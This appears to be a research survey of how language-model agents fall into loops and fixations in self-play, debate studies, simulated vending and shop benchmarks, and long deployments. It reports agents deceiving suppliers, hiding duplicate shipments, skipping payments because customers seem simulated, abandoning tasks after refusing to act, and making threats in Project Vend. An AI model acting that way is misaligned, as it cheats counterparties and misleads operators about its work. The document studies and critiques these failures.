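The open-ended version of this test is a single conversation, so the turn at which the habit returned does not generalize. It is also unclear why the habit returned. The prohibitions stayed in the transcript but made up a shrinking share of it, and a model that gradually stopped following them would look the same as one drawn back to an attractor.

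#### What readers objected to

Several readers questioned the survey's setup. One pointed out that all five opening prompts have a free-spirited tone, which could by itself encourage spiritual or effusive replies, and suggested trying a clinical tone. The climbing conversations partly address this concern for GPT-5.2, but not for the other models.

Another reader noticed that the copies of Claude Opus 4.5 seemed to treat the conversation as one between two AI systems from the first turn, although nothing in the stated system prompt indicated this, and suspected that those runs had used a different prompt. The reader also disputed one reported ending, in which a copy of Claude claimed to have been human all along. This happened in one conversation, which would have continued without the 30-turn limit.

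Readers also ran tests with GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. About 30 conversations with open prompts mostly ended in repeated bullet points about some subject, often a future technology. But when one side was given a persona called Fi, both sides wrote in solemn fragments about stillness and breath, although Fi's description was not in that style. If this difference holds up, GPT-4o conversations have at least two possible endings, and the opening text determines which one they reach. A test that uses five similar opening prompts can therefore find one ending and miss the others.

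### Trying to map several states in one model

Bricknell (2026), in *Mapping LLM attractor states*, set out to find all the attractors of DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model. Bricknell gave the model each of the 1,000 longest conversations in a public collection of chats with language models, then asked it to "feel into" whichever part of the conversation was most alive. An embedding model turned the 1,000 answers into vectors, and four methods of choosing the number of clusters all gave five.

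Bricknell then tried to predict the cluster from the conversation alone. A simple classifier, trained on 500 conversations and tested on the other 500, reached an average kappa of 0.505 over 20 random splits. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, where 0 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect agreement.

That is real predictive power, but much of it probably comes from the subject matter. About a fifth of the conversations were close to pornographic, and they account for a cluster of "sensual" answers. Another cluster is answers in languages other than English. A reader objected that the question about feelings could be producing the clusters, and proposed a quite different prompt, such as asking the model to describe its current processing state, to see whether the same five clusters appeared.

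Bricknell's experiment does not establish that these states are attractors in the sense used in this field. Bricknell took one answer from each conversation and never let the model continue from it, so the experiment cannot show that DeepSeek-V3 stays in any of these states or returns to one after a disturbance. It does offer a way to collect varied starting points, which the self-play studies lack.

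### When two different models debate

Even if each model has its own typical ending, a conversation between two different models can take a new route to a familiar ending. In one conversation from the February survey, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast invented a color called "synchroil", wrote a covenant to honor it and performed a ritual. Then Claude observed that they were only repeating their own outputs, and Grok agreed. They closed with wave emoji and silence.

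Ko and Geiping studied where conversations between models end up by having models debate 20 controversial topics, from school uniforms to the death penalty, for 20 turns each. One side received a statement in favor and the other a statement against, and the prompt called the setting an online discussion forum. The two sides were either the same model (self-play) or different models (mixed play).

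The paper's abstract gives seven models, its method section lists ten, and its table of self-play results has eight. Ko and Geiping report mixed-debate results for seven of those eight. The eighth, Claude Opus 4.5, appears only in self-play conversations of ten turns.

#### Do the models end in separate regions?

Ko and Geiping converted every reply into an embedding of 384 numbers. From each one they subtracted the average embedding for its topic, so that a debate about zoos would not look different from one about taxes merely because of its subject. The last reply of a debate is its endpoint. For each model A they then computed a basin separation score:

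S(A) = min over B ≠ A of D(A,B) / W(A)

W(A) measures the spread of A's endpoints as their average squared distance from their center. D(A,B) is the average squared distance between an endpoint of A and an endpoint of another model B, and the minimum selects the model whose endpoints are closest to A's. Ko and Geiping count a score above 1 as separation, and all eight models scored above 1.

Unfortunately, every possible set of endpoints passes this test. The average squared distance between two groups of points always equals the spread of the first, plus the spread of the second, plus the squared distance d(A,B)² between their centers. Substituting this gives

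S(A) = 1 + min over B ≠ A of [W(B) + d(A,B)²] / W(A)

and nothing in the added term can be negative. Two models with the same center and the same spread, which no one could tell apart by this measure, would each score 2.

| Model | Spread W | Separation S | Change in spread, first to last turn | Partnerward pull |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Flash | 0.07 | 4.08 | × 0.60 | 0.54 |
| Qwen 3.5 | 0.14 | 2.39 | × 0.87 | 0.36 |
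| GPT-4o mini | 0.14 | 2.05 | × 0.63 | 0.44 |
| Claude Haiku | 0.30 | 2.31 | × 1.49 | 0.27 |
| Grok 4.1 | 0.31 | 1.55 | × 1.48 | 0.52 |
| Nemotron | 0.37 | 1.50 | × 1.51 | 0.59 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 0.38 | 1.81 | × 1.31 | 0.67 |
| Claude Opus | 0.57 | 1.84 | × 2.59 | – |

Four of the eight models score below 2. For each of them, the closest other model is Gemini Flash, whose endpoints are on average nearer to that model's center than the model's own endpoints are. The score therefore can't establish separate basins. The models may still be distinguishable, because a tight group of endpoints can lie inside a loose one and have a different center.

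Ko and Geiping's silhouette values are better evidence. A silhouette value runs from −1 to 1 and compares how close each endpoint is to its own group and to the nearest other group. Grouping by model gave 0.066, which is weak, but randomly shuffled labels almost never gave a value that high (p < 0.001). Grouping by topic gave a slightly negative value, which is unsurprising because they had already subtracted each topic's average.

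The pattern also held in three checks. Trajectories still separated by model when both sides had the neutral role of "discussant", so the assigned disagreement did not create the differences. Selected self-play debates, repeated with three random seeds, ended in comparable regions. A different embedding model gave broadly the same geometry.

Models tend to end in different places, but this doesn't show that those places are attractors. An attractor should bring runs from different starting points closer together, and the fourth column of the table shows this for only three of the eight models. In the other five, debates on different topics were further apart at the last turn than at the first. Ko and Geiping therefore describe broad regions that still depend on the topic, and call them "attractor-like".

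#### Which model moves toward the other?

The mixed debates test whether one model can draw another away from its usual ending. Let s(A) be A's endpoint in self-play on some topic, s(B) the endpoint of B in self-play on the same topic, and m(A) the place where A ends when it debates B. The partnerward pull on A is

α(A|B) = [m(A) − s(A)] · [s(B) − s(A)] / |s(B) − s(A)|²

The dot product measures only the part of A's movement that lies along the line from A's usual ending to B's. A pull of 0 means that A did not move along that line, 0.5 means that it went halfway, and 1 means that it went the full distance. Subtracting one model's pull from the other's shows which moved further toward its partner's usual ending.

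Nearly all the pulls fell between 0 and 1. On average, the two endpoints were 23.6% closer together than in self-play, but the pairs varied widely. GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 nano closed 68% of the gap, whereas Grok 4.1 and Gemini Flash ended up about as far apart as in self-play.

Claude Haiku 4.5 moved least, with an average pull of 0.27, and its partners moved more toward it than it did toward them. The difference was large with Nemotron (0.54), GPT-4o mini (0.51) and Gemini Flash (0.48), and smaller with Grok (0.26). With Qwen 3.5 it was only 0.04, and the confidence interval includes zero. The data support the conclusion that Claude Haiku dominates four of its five partners, although Ko and Geiping write at one point that it dominates all of them.

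GPT-4.1 nano had the highest pull, 0.67, and they present it as the most malleable model. This finding is much weaker. The results list 17 pairings, of which one, Grok and Qwen, appears twice. The remaining 16 are every possible pair among six models, plus a single pair for GPT-4.1 nano. It debated only GPT-4o mini, another small OpenAI model, so nobody knows how it would respond to Claude or Grok. (In the conclusion, the example of a malleable model becomes GPT-4o mini, which actually moved less than four of the other six.)

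The formula also has an upward bias. Part of the distance between s(A) and s(B) comes from chance wording in A's single self-play debate. A new debate would not repeat that wording even if A ignored its partner, and in a space with this many dimensions, the formula counts some of that difference as movement toward B. The bias is larger for models whose endings vary more from run to run.

This could inflate the result for GPT-4.1 nano, whose endpoints are far more spread out than GPT-4o mini's. It makes the result for Claude Haiku more convincing, because Haiku moved less than GPT-4o mini and Gemini Flash even though its endpoints are more spread out than theirs.

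Ko and Geiping did compute a baseline of roughly this kind for sideways movement, the part of each displacement that lies off the line between the two usual endings. Sideways movement averaged 0.82 of the line's length in mixed debates, and 0.75 when they replaced the mixed endpoint with the same model's self-play endpoint on another topic. Ordinary differences between topics could therefore account for most of the sideways movement, which makes it weak evidence that mixed debates lead somewhere new.

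#### What changes in the text

To find out what these movements consist of, Ko and Geiping had another language model, GPT-OSS-20B, rate every turn for traits such as agreement, flattery and commentary on the conversation itself. On a scale from 0 to 1, Claude Haiku scored 0.33 for commentary and Qwen 3.5 scored 0.12. Models paired with Claude Haiku also commented on the conversation more than they did in self-play, and this increase was larger than with any other partner.

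This fits with Anthropic's finding that Claude Haiku 4.5 talks about the conversation itself more than anything else when it can choose the topic. The two experiments used different prompts and measures, so their agreement is some of the best evidence that a model carries this kind of habit from one setting to another.

The debates grew friendlier, although the prompts set the two sides against each other. Between the first three turns and the last three, average agreement rose from 0.28 to 0.69 on a scale from −1 to 1, and the share of rebuttals fell from 16% to 6%. Hedging also dropped sharply.

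Friendlier language did not always mean a change of position. After each turn, the models filled in a questionnaire about the topic. The GPT, Gemini and Qwen models usually drifted toward neutral answers, whichever side they started on, and GPT models told to oppose a proposal sometimes came to support it. Grok's arguments for and against became similar in the embedding, but its declared positions stayed far apart.

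## Loops and fixations in long simulated tasks

The models in open-ended conversations had no task, and almost everything they read came from another copy of themselves. An agent with a job has a goal, which gives it a reason to drop a habit that isn't working. It also keeps receiving text it did not write, such as sales figures or error messages. Either of these could stop it from settling into a loop. Researchers have tested this with simulated businesses, which run long enough to reveal loops and the losses they cause.

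### Running a vending machine

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) puts language models in charge of a vending machine. The agent starts with $500 and pays a $2 daily fee. It researches products on the web, orders them from wholesalers by email, and directs a sub-agent, a second program that stocks the machine, sets prices and collects cash. GPT-4o writes the wholesalers' replies and estimates how strongly each product's sales depend on its price.

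At each step the model receives the last 30,000 tokens of the run, and it can store notes in three databases. Each tool call advances the simulated clock by five minutes to five hours, and one tool skips to the next day. If the model replies without calling a tool, the software sends a reminder: "Continue on your mission by using your tools." A run ends after 2,000 messages, or earlier if the agent fails to pay the fee for ten days in a row. Each model had five runs.

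The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, finished with an average of $2,218 in cash and stock, compared with $844 for the one person who tried the task. In its worst run it sold nothing, and six of the nine models had at least one run without a sale.

### From a late delivery to the FBI

Most of the failures that Backlund and Petersson traced began with the same small mistake. When the agent places an order, it gets an email with an expected arrival date. On the morning of that date, it assumes the goods have arrived and sends the sub-agent to stock the machine. But the goods may arrive later in the day, in which case the sub-agent reports an error that waiting a few hours would fix.

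In Claude 3.5 Sonnet's shortest run, the agent had also misread a rule and expected to fail after ten days without sales. At message 190 it searched for emergency contacts for vending machine failures, and three messages later it asked an "Executive Team" to intervene. At message 245 it announced that the business was closing.

The daily fee continued, and the agent took this for theft. At message 311 it reported unauthorized charges, and at message 359 it wrote to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center about an "ongoing automated cyber financial crime". It had lost $24 by its own count, and the remaining $476 would have covered the fee for another 238 days.

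From message 391, the agent refused the reminders, saying that the business was dead and the matter belonged to law enforcement. Its replies turned into mock entries in a crime database, then a proclamation in the name of the laws of physics, then a bracketed note that no further response was possible. Its last message, number 1,076, was blank. Some of the self-play conversations also ended in blank messages, but here the agent was replying only to a fixed reminder.

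The environment failed to correct the agent for two different reasons. At first the agent still read new information, but it interpreted each item to fit the story it already had, so it took a routine fee as evidence of a crime. Later, in the published excerpts, it stopped using its tools. Only tool calls advance the simulated clock, so once the agent stopped acting, time stopped too and the environment could no longer disturb the loop. The agent had nothing left to read except its own output and the same sentence repeated over and over.

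Claude 3.5 Haiku checked its inventory once, before an order had arrived, and concluded that the supplier had taken its money and sent nothing. The goods later arrived in storage, but Haiku never looked there again. Instead, it emailed the supplier every day. Its deadlines for legal action shrank from 30 days to one second, and its demands grew to $30,926.50 for an order worth $272.50. Haiku kept using its tools throughout, so days passed and the daily fee used up its money.

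### One run that stayed stuck and one that recovered

The worst run by o3-mini, an OpenAI model, also started with a delivery that had not yet arrived. Later the model began writing "I'll now advance the simulation to the next day" instead of calling the tool that does so. After each reminder, it wrote almost the same sentence again, and this continued for about 1,300 messages until the run reached its limit. This is close to the exact repetition seen in rewriting loops, and each exchange added another example of the mistake to the text the model was continuing.

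Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash also gave up, but it recovered. At message 245 it wrote that its business had failed. More than 700 messages later it was writing pleas for something to do and offering to write a screenplay about a sentient vending machine. It then began to narrate its actions as a third-person story, in which the agent reluctantly checked its inbox. Still narrating, it worked out at message 1,081 from the date on an old email that the goods had arrived after the failed attempt to stock them. It sent the sub-agent to try again and made some sales.

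Gemini's replies varied a lot while it was stuck, and one of them happened to lead back to a fact that contradicted its mistake. The published o3-mini replies hardly varied. Variety may be what lets an agent escape, which would fit Farid's finding that escape from repetition loops depends on the sampler occasionally drawing an unlikely token. The evidence here is weak, though, because these are single runs of two different models, picked because they were striking. Gemini's state was at most metastable, since it ended. The o3-mini state may also have been metastable, with an exit that would have come after message 2,000.

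Backlund and Petersson changed the daily fee charged to GPT-4o mini to test whether financial pressure keeps an agent working. At $5 a day, every run ended before day 100. Removing the fee did not increase sales, because the agent got into loops of waiting for the next day. A daily fee can bankrupt a stuck agent, but it may also help keep an agent from getting stuck, though the evidence is weak with only five runs per setting.

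### Does a full context explain the failures?

Backlund and Petersson concluded that growing input cannot fully explain why agents fail. They compared the day each model's visible history filled up, when old information starts to drop out, with the day its sales stopped, averaging both over the model's runs. If the loss of old information caused the failures, sales should stop soon after the history filled up. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's history was full on day 51, but its sales stopped on day 102. Claude 3.5 Haiku stopped selling on day 8, more than three weeks before its history was full. Across the nine models, the correlation between the two dates was 0.167.

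With only nine averages, a correlation of 0.167 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.56 to 0.75, so a fairly strong relationship is still possible. The result also depends on one model, Gemini 2.0 Pro, which stopped selling on day 25, although its history was not full until day 111. Without that model, the correlation is 0.81. The model's average and worst results are identical to the cent, which suggests that its figures come from one run.

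A correlation of 0.81 wouldn't prove the suspicion right either, because an agent that uses few messages per simulated day will reach both dates later, whatever causes it to fail. The date of the last sale also isn't always a failure date, since a run can keep selling until it hits the message limit. Comparing the dates run by run, and in messages instead of days, would be much more informative.

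Backlund and Petersson tested more directly whether agents fail because they can't see far enough back. They ran GPT-4o mini with 10,000, 30,000 and 60,000 tokens of visible history, and the agents that could see more did worse, which is evidence against that idea. Possible explanations include that models handle long inputs less well and that a longer history contains more of the agent's own failed attempts. The result may also be due to chance. With 30,000 tokens, only two of the five runs increased their net worth, so a couple of good or bad runs could change the order of the three settings.

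### Newer models on a harder version

Newer models have long since replaced all the models in these tests. *Vending-Bench 2*, from Andon Labs, the company Backlund and Petersson founded, extends the task to a full simulated year, or 3,000 to 6,000 messages. It adds late deliveries, customers who demand refunds, and suppliers who try to cheat the agent or go out of business. It also gives the agent better tools for notes and reminders. The agent's score is its final bank balance.

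*AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, reports that Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led in November 2026 with $16,484, followed by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with $15,515. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, a page that tracks the results, cites an Andon Labs estimate that a strong human strategy could earn about $63,000.

Andon Labs publishes a spread next to each average. These are some of the figures from its September top ten:

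| Model | Average final balance | Spread | Spread as share of average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | ± $1,074 | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | ± $2,094 | 19% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,937 | ± $1,181 | 11% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $9,619 | ± $1,338 | 14% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | $7,343 | ± $373 | 5% |

None of the top-ten averages can include a run like Claude 3.5 Sonnet's worst one, because all ten published spreads are below 20% of the average. If one run in five ended with nothing and the other four did equally well, the standard deviation would be 56% of the average and the standard error 25%. Any variation among the other four would make both larger, so the conclusion holds whether the published spreads are standard deviations or standard errors.

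The spread might still not show a later collapse, because a run that stalls in October keeps what it has earned and loses only $2 a day from then on. Tool use is better evidence of whether runs collapse late. Andon Labs observed that the top models tend to use their tools at a steady rate all year. In the original benchmark, every model's tool use fell over time.

Some of the remaining spread comes from the simulation. *E-Commerce Bench* (2026) points out that a language model writes the suppliers' replies, so two runs of the same agent can meet different suppliers. It is also hard to tell from the final balance what caused it, an objection that *AutoVend* (2026) raises against this family of tests. Grok 4.3, for example, averaged $35, according to Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026). Unless balances can go below zero, every run must have lost most of the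 initial $500. That is a commercial collapse, but an agent can go broke through bad purchases without ever entering a loop.

#### A suspicion that lasted all year

Claude Fable 5.2 finished twelfth in November with $9,628, and its runs showed something closer to a fixation. According to 新智元's summary of Andon Labs' account, the model's reasoning kept returning to whether it was being tested. It treated a supplier's bankruptcy as a trap and a customer's complaint as a test question. It placed orders too small to qualify for wholesale prices, bargained weakly, and paid about 40% more for the same goods. Andon Labs attributes only part of the poor result to this caution.

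The model's suspicion that it was in a test was correct, which makes this fixation an awkward case. Evidence might have corrected an unfounded fixation, but nothing that happens in a test can rule out that it is one. The model also recalled from the original paper that each product has a price elasticity, a reference price and a base level of sales, which is how the first version of the benchmark works. A newer model's score therefore partly reflects what it has read about the benchmark.

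Knowing about the simulation can change behavior in other ways. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that an earlier version of the model reasoned that it could skip a payment because customers were "part of the simulation anyway".

Andon Labs' recent reports deal mostly with misconduct of this kind. Claude Opus 5.5 multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that the results were its old prices. Grok 4.7 wrote a policy of hiding duplicate shipments into its notes. Such a policy can have a wider effect than a lie in one negotiation email because it can influence every later step in which the model reads its notes.

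### Giving up and narrowing in an online shop

Other simulations show that models from 2026 still settle into failing patterns, though less dramatically. In *MerchantBench*, Shi, Tao and colleagues (2026) had agents run an online store for 365 simulated days, using data on 98,843 real products from a Chinese wholesale marketplace. The agents held no stock, could list up to 50 products at once, and could act every 12 simulated hours, 730 times in all. Refunds and bad reviews appeared only long after the decisions that caused them.

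The study tested eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8, with two kinds of software around them. ReAct is a minimal loop, and Hermes adds long-term memory and reusable skills. Each combination was run three times, for 48 runs in total. The best combination, Qwen3.7-Max with Hermes, earned 27.3% of the average for three people with no e-commerce experience. Six of the 16 combinations earned less than a simple fixed rule that removed inactive products and filled empty slots from the daily market report.

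Many agents gradually stopped acting. Shi and colleagues measured the share of opportunities in which an agent used at least one tool, then took the lowest share over any 30-day period. People scored 100%, while Kimi K2.6 scored 10.6% with ReAct and Qwen3.7-Max scored 11.1%. As Qwen3.7-Max did less, checks on suppliers grew from 14% to 34% of its tool calls. It had mostly stopped looking for new products or changing prices, and instead reacted to problems as they arose.

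Low activity didn't always mean low earnings. Qwen3.7-Max with Hermes scored only 22.2% on the same measure and still earned the most, though the standard deviation across its three runs was 55% of their average. GPT-5.6 Sol with ReAct was almost never idle (99.4%) and its results varied by only 3.3%, but it earned about a third less. Inactivity is a recognizable pattern, but these results don't show how much of the gap between the agents and the human participants it explains.

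#### What happened to false beliefs

Three of the runs show what can keep such a pattern going. On day 104, one Kimi K2.6 agent concluded that its store could not recover, although it still had useful options. It then did nothing in 355 of its remaining 523 opportunities to act. This is the nearest equivalent to Sonnet's refusals, but the agent was not completely inactive, since it acted in the other 168.

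A Claude Opus 4.8 agent decided that removing weak products would send more customers to the rest. In this simulation, demand for each product is independent, so each removal only lost sales. The agent kept removing products, going from 47 on day 54 to three on day 322.

On day 282, a Qwen3.7-Max agent misremembered day 285 as the last day and stopped replacing products, although 83 days remained. It corrected the error only after day 285 had passed.

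The last two errors differ in how the environment could expose them. A wrong end date is disproved on a known day. No single day could disprove the theory about weak products, because sales fluctuate and a shrinking store always has other possible explanations. That may be why the wrong date lasted a few days and the theory lasted most of a year. But this can't be the full explanation, since Claude 3.5 Sonnet explained away a clear contradiction when the fee continued after it had closed its business.

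Shi and colleagues chose these runs as illustrations and do not report how many of the 48 contained similar episodes, so their results show that such collapses still occur, but not how often. Newer versions of several of the models have since come out.

### Maximizing one quantity without limit

A business can always aim to make more money, so an agent that keeps pursuing more is doing its job. In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) used goals for which more is not always better to examine whether language models behave like "runaway optimizers", which push one quantity ever higher at the expense of everything else. AI safety researchers usually associate that danger with agents trained by reinforcement learning.

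At each step of these tasks, the model reads a few numbers and a reward, then chooses how much to consume or harvest. There are no maps, shops or emails. In the first task, the model draws on a resource that grows back, and must not take so much that it impairs regrowth. In the second, it keeps one quantity near a target despite random changes, which biologists call homeostasis. The third task has two such quantities, each with its own target.

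In the fourth, the model divides a limited harvest between two goods, and each additional unit of a good adds less reward than the last. For example, if the reward is √a + √b for amounts a and b, and the model can take ten units in total, five of each gives 4.47, while ten of one gives 3.16. If the reward were a + b, both choices would give 10, so ignoring one good would not reduce the reward.

Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta, in *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes on Biologically and Economically aligned AI safety*, report results for two models, identified only as Model A and Model B. They describe the frequency of failures in words and give no rates. Both models largely succeeded with a single target. With two targets, both models "systematically failed" by pushing one quantity far beyond its target, and one model sometimes consumed more at each step than at the one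 before. With two goods, both models frequently maximized one good and ignored the other. A hint that the task required balance helped considerably but didn't eliminate the failures.

The timing makes this relevant to long runs. The models typically did well at first, so they evidently understood the task. They failed later, while the context window was still far from full, and once a model had started failing, it usually did not recover. Some trials succeeded to the end. This pattern fits a metastable state that eventually ends by chance, but a slow buildup that differs between trials would look much the same.

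#### Runaway optimizer or copycat?

Pihlakas and Kuriakose believe that the models are only superficially balanced, and that their effective goal shifts over time toward maximizing a single measure. One proposed cause is that training adds up objectives linearly, as in the a + b example, so a model never learns why balance matters. They also offer a rival explanation, "self-imitation drift", in which the model predicts its next action increasingly from its recent actions and less from its instructions.

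Several of the observations fit copying better than runaway maximization. In the first task, Model A let the resource grow as far as it could and then took too little, often in a needless back-and-forth pattern, whereas a runaway maximizer would have taken too much. In one trial with two targets, the model stopped correcting both quantities, which maximizes nothing but would result from copying "no correction" from the previous steps.

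The accelerating consumption is harder to explain by copying, because a model that repeated its last action would consume a constant amount. To accelerate, it would have to continue a trend, such as following 10, 12 and 14 with 16. Language models are good at this, so the explanation is possible, but it requires a broader definition of copying. Copying alone also doesn't explain why one target was easy and two were hard, since a model can fall into repetition in either case.

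The hint's effect is not enough to identify the cause, because the hint could work either by correcting a mistaken goal or by making the early actions more balanced, which would give the model a better pattern to copy.

Replacing the model's record of recent actions would separate the two explanations. Experimenters could stop a trial just after it goes wrong and swap in a balanced record from a successful trial, leaving the instructions and current numbers unchanged. If the model returns to balanced choices, it was following its record. If it goes back to maximizing one quantity, the tendency does not depend on that record. The reverse swap, which puts a record of runaway consumption into a trial that is going well, would show whether the pattern alone can start the failure.

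## Agents left to run for weeks and months

In long deployments, operators routinely install a newly released model in a project that has already run for weeks, which changes the model but keeps the agent's record. Changing the record while keeping the model takes a planned experiment. Long deployments also outlast most simulations and expose agents to current news, paying customers and people who enjoy provoking them. But almost nobody runs the same deployment twice, so it is hard to tell whether a behavior reflects the model's tendencies or chance events in that deployment.

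### Four radio stations

In December 2025, Andon Labs gave four models a radio station each and left them on air around the clock. *We let four AIs run radio stations. Here's what happened* (Andon Labs, May 2026) describes the first half year. Each agent started with $20 to buy songs and was given the same instructions to develop a radio personality and make a profit. The prompt also included the sentence "As far as you know, you will broadcast forever." The agents bought music, planned the schedule, spoke between songs, answered phone calls and posts on X, searched the web and looked for sponsors. Gemini's station sold a month of advertising for $45.

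The station run by Google's Gemini has the clearest time course:

| Date | Model | What the station broadcast |
|---|---|---|
| December 10 | Gemini 3 Pro | Warm, conversational introductions to songs |
| Four days later | Gemini 3 Pro | Mass tragedies paired with ironic songs |
| From December 17 | Gemini 3 Flash | Corporate jargon, such as "structural recalibration" |
| January 6 | Gemini 3 Flash | First use of "Stay in the manifest" |
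| January 10 | Gemini 3 Flash | The phrase 80 times a day |
| January 14 | Gemini 3 Flash | The phrase 229 times a day |
| By February | Gemini 3 Flash | One template in roughly 99% of the commentary |

The agent also fixated on tragedies. In one broadcast, it described the 1970 Bhola cyclone, which killed an estimated 500,000 people, and then played "Timber", a pop song with the line "It's going down". Its reasoning shows that it chose the song for that line.

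The catchphrase went from its first use to 80 uses a day in four days, but its daily use less than tripled over the next four. One would expect this slowdown as a phrase nears a ceiling. If a song lasts four minutes, a station has room for about 360 announcements a day, so a sign-off used once per announcement can't keep doubling. However, three counts are too few to fit a curve.

The final template was less rigid than an exact loop. It had eight show names tied to the time of day, including "The System Pulse" at 4 a.m. and "The Operational Manifest" at 5 a.m., but the paragraph structure, jargon and sign-off stayed the same throughout. So the agent was still responding to the clock, and its broadcasts followed a daily cycle. Time kept moving for this agent, unlike in Vending-Bench, where Claude 3.5 Sonnet stopped time by no longer using its tools.

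#### Grok, Claude and GPT

xAI's Grok repeated itself more literally. It announced that the weather was 56 degrees with clear skies about every three minutes for 84 days, which comes to roughly 40,000 announcements. The weather can't have been like that for 84 days and nights, and the agent could have looked it up. Later it became fixated on UFOs. One broadcast from that period reads out the number of a schedule block, jokes about aliens, and still gives the weather as 56 degrees with clear skies. The new fixation had joined the old one without replacing it.

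Andon Labs' co-founder, posting as lukaspetersson, announced the project on the forum Hacker News in *We let AIs run radio stations*. Readers who tuned in heard Grok's station repeat one line about playing "All Blues" by Miles Davis, in slightly different voices. Another listener heard it still repeating the line five hours after the first report. Another reported that the station's statistics page listed 228 plays of the dance track "Sandstorm" in 14 days.

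One reader guessed that the transcript had outgrown the context window and pushed out the instructions. Petersson answered that the station was broken because Grok 4.3 was "not doing so well". Nobody in the discussion tested either explanation. Another listener heard the agent thank a donor who had asked for more variety and then pick a tune by Bill Evans, the pianist on "All Blues". This suggests that an outside message could at least interrupt the loop.

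Claude's station changed subject and tone after US immigration agents killed Renee Good. It broadcast about tear gas in Minneapolis and introduced Katy Perry's "Roar" as a song about refusing to be silent. One reader of Andon Labs' post wrote that the agent decided it was overworked and unappreciated, and quit. Another wrote that Claude was always trying to start a revolution, which suggests that the protest language continued after the news story that triggered it. The agent's prompt included an instruction to expect to broadcast forever, which may have contributed to the complaint about work.

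OpenAI's GPT drew the least comment. One reader mentioned it only for being as inoffensive as possible, which fits a station that stayed steady.

The Decoder's *Four AI models ran radio stations for six months* concludes that four entirely different personalities emerged from the same setup. The personalities did differ, but that doesn't show that the models caused the differences, because the stations also had different callers, bought different songs and found different news. One Hacker News reader asked whether two separate Claudes would develop similar personalities. The experiment had only one Claude station, so it can't answer that question.

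Petersson explained that the project was meant to find out which model runs a station best, not to produce good radio. Unlike most operators, Andon Labs could therefore leave a broken station broken, so the 84 days of clear skies are some evidence of how long a pattern lasts when nobody repairs it.

### When the model changes and the station stays

Switching to a new model changes how the agent chooses its next step, but the songs, the schedule and any saved history can stay the same. In principle, this helps to locate the cause of a pattern. If the new model keeps using an old catchphrase, it is probably picking it up from the saved text. If it drops the phrase at once, the text alone wasn't enough to sustain it.

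Gemini's station looks like a case of the second kind, since the warm style of its first week gave way to jargon after Gemini 3 Flash took over from Pro. This is weak evidence that Flash is more prone to jargon than Pro, because Pro ran the station for only seven days and Flash ran it for 132. The catchphrase took 20 days to appear under Flash, so a habit that developed that slowly could not have appeared during Pro's week. Pro had also developed its own fixation by the fourth day.

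A new tool, a different rule for trimming the history, or a software edit around the time of a model change could also have altered the broadcasts, and each station has only one run, so there is no comparison to rule these out. One way to test the model's effect would be to save the station's state on December 17 and restart, say, ten copies from it, five with each model, all receiving the same recorded news and calls. If the Flash copies all drifted into jargon and the Pro copies did not, the model would be the likely cause. If each Flash copy drifted into a different catchphrase, the model would explain the tendency to adopt a catchphrase but not which one a copy adopted.

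### A shop in an office

Anthropic and Andon Labs also replaced models during *Project Vend*, in which an agent nicknamed Claudius ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The first phase lasted about a month in 2025 and used Claude Sonnet 3.7. Employees ordered goods over Slack, while Andon Labs' staff restocked the shelves and posed as the wholesaler.

The best-known episode began on March 31, when Claudius hallucinated a conversation about restocking with Sarah, a nonexistent Andon Labs employee. When a real employee pointed this out, Claudius threatened to find another restocking service. Overnight it claimed to have signed a contract in person at the Simpsons' address. The next morning it said it would put on a blue blazer and a red tie and deliver products itself. When employees objected that it had no body, it tried to send many emails to Anthropic's security team.

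Then Claudius worked out that it was April Fool's Day. Its notes recorded a meeting with security, also invented, in which it was told that it had been modified to believe it was human as a joke. After telling employees this, it went back to normal. So a second false belief, which depended on the date, ended the first. Anthropic doesn't know what triggered the episode or how Claudius recovered.

Claudius's habit of giving discounts is better evidence of an attractor-like state, because it returned after an employee challenged it. The employee asked why Claudius offered 25% off to Anthropic staff when they made up 99% of its customers. Claudius agreed with the criticism and, after more discussion, announced that it would abolish discount codes, but within days it was offering them again. However, customers kept asking for discounts, and their requests may have caused the agent to resume them.

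#### The second phase

The second phase used Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5, along with better tools and new instructions. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that the shop did much better, but the new models were still too eager to please. Anthropic suspects this comes from training models to be helpful, which would affect all three models. It could instead have carried over from one model to the next through the shop's records and customers.

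To make Claudius stricter, the operators added a second agent based on the same model, Seymour Cash, as its chief executive. Discounts fell by about 80%, and the number of items given away halved. But Seymour Cash tripled the number of refunds and doubled the store credits, both of which give up the whole price. It also approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. Part of the generosity had moved to refunds and store credits, so anyone who tracked only discounts would have thought it was nearly gone.

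The two agents sometimes chatted all night. In one exchange, Cash declared "ETERNAL TRANSCENDENCE INFINITE COMPLETE", and Claudius confirmed it. The messages still referred to the business, mentioning $527 and an "infinite pipeline" across four continents. Anthropic notes the resemblance to the "spiritual bliss" state. These agents had a job, tools and an income to manage, so having a task does not rule out such exchanges. At night, though, they probably had few customers to interrupt them, which made the set-up close to self-play.

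Andon Labs' *Safety Report* (2025) describes the same kind of escalation. By then the company had installed seven real vending machines, run by agents based on six models and used by more than 500 people. Many of the models slipped into grandiose language, which "seemingly grows over time" as they interact with themselves and each other. The agents' messages to each other were consistently longer and less professional than their messages to customers.

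In the most extreme example, customers wanted refunds that only the staff could issue, and the staff had not answered for a while. A chief executive agent based on Claude Sonnet 4 wrote pages about a "nuclear payment apocalypse" and filled its records with meaningless notes and tasks. In the worst cases of such escalation, the agents stopped using their tools efficiently. Andon Labs gives no measurements of how the escalation grew.

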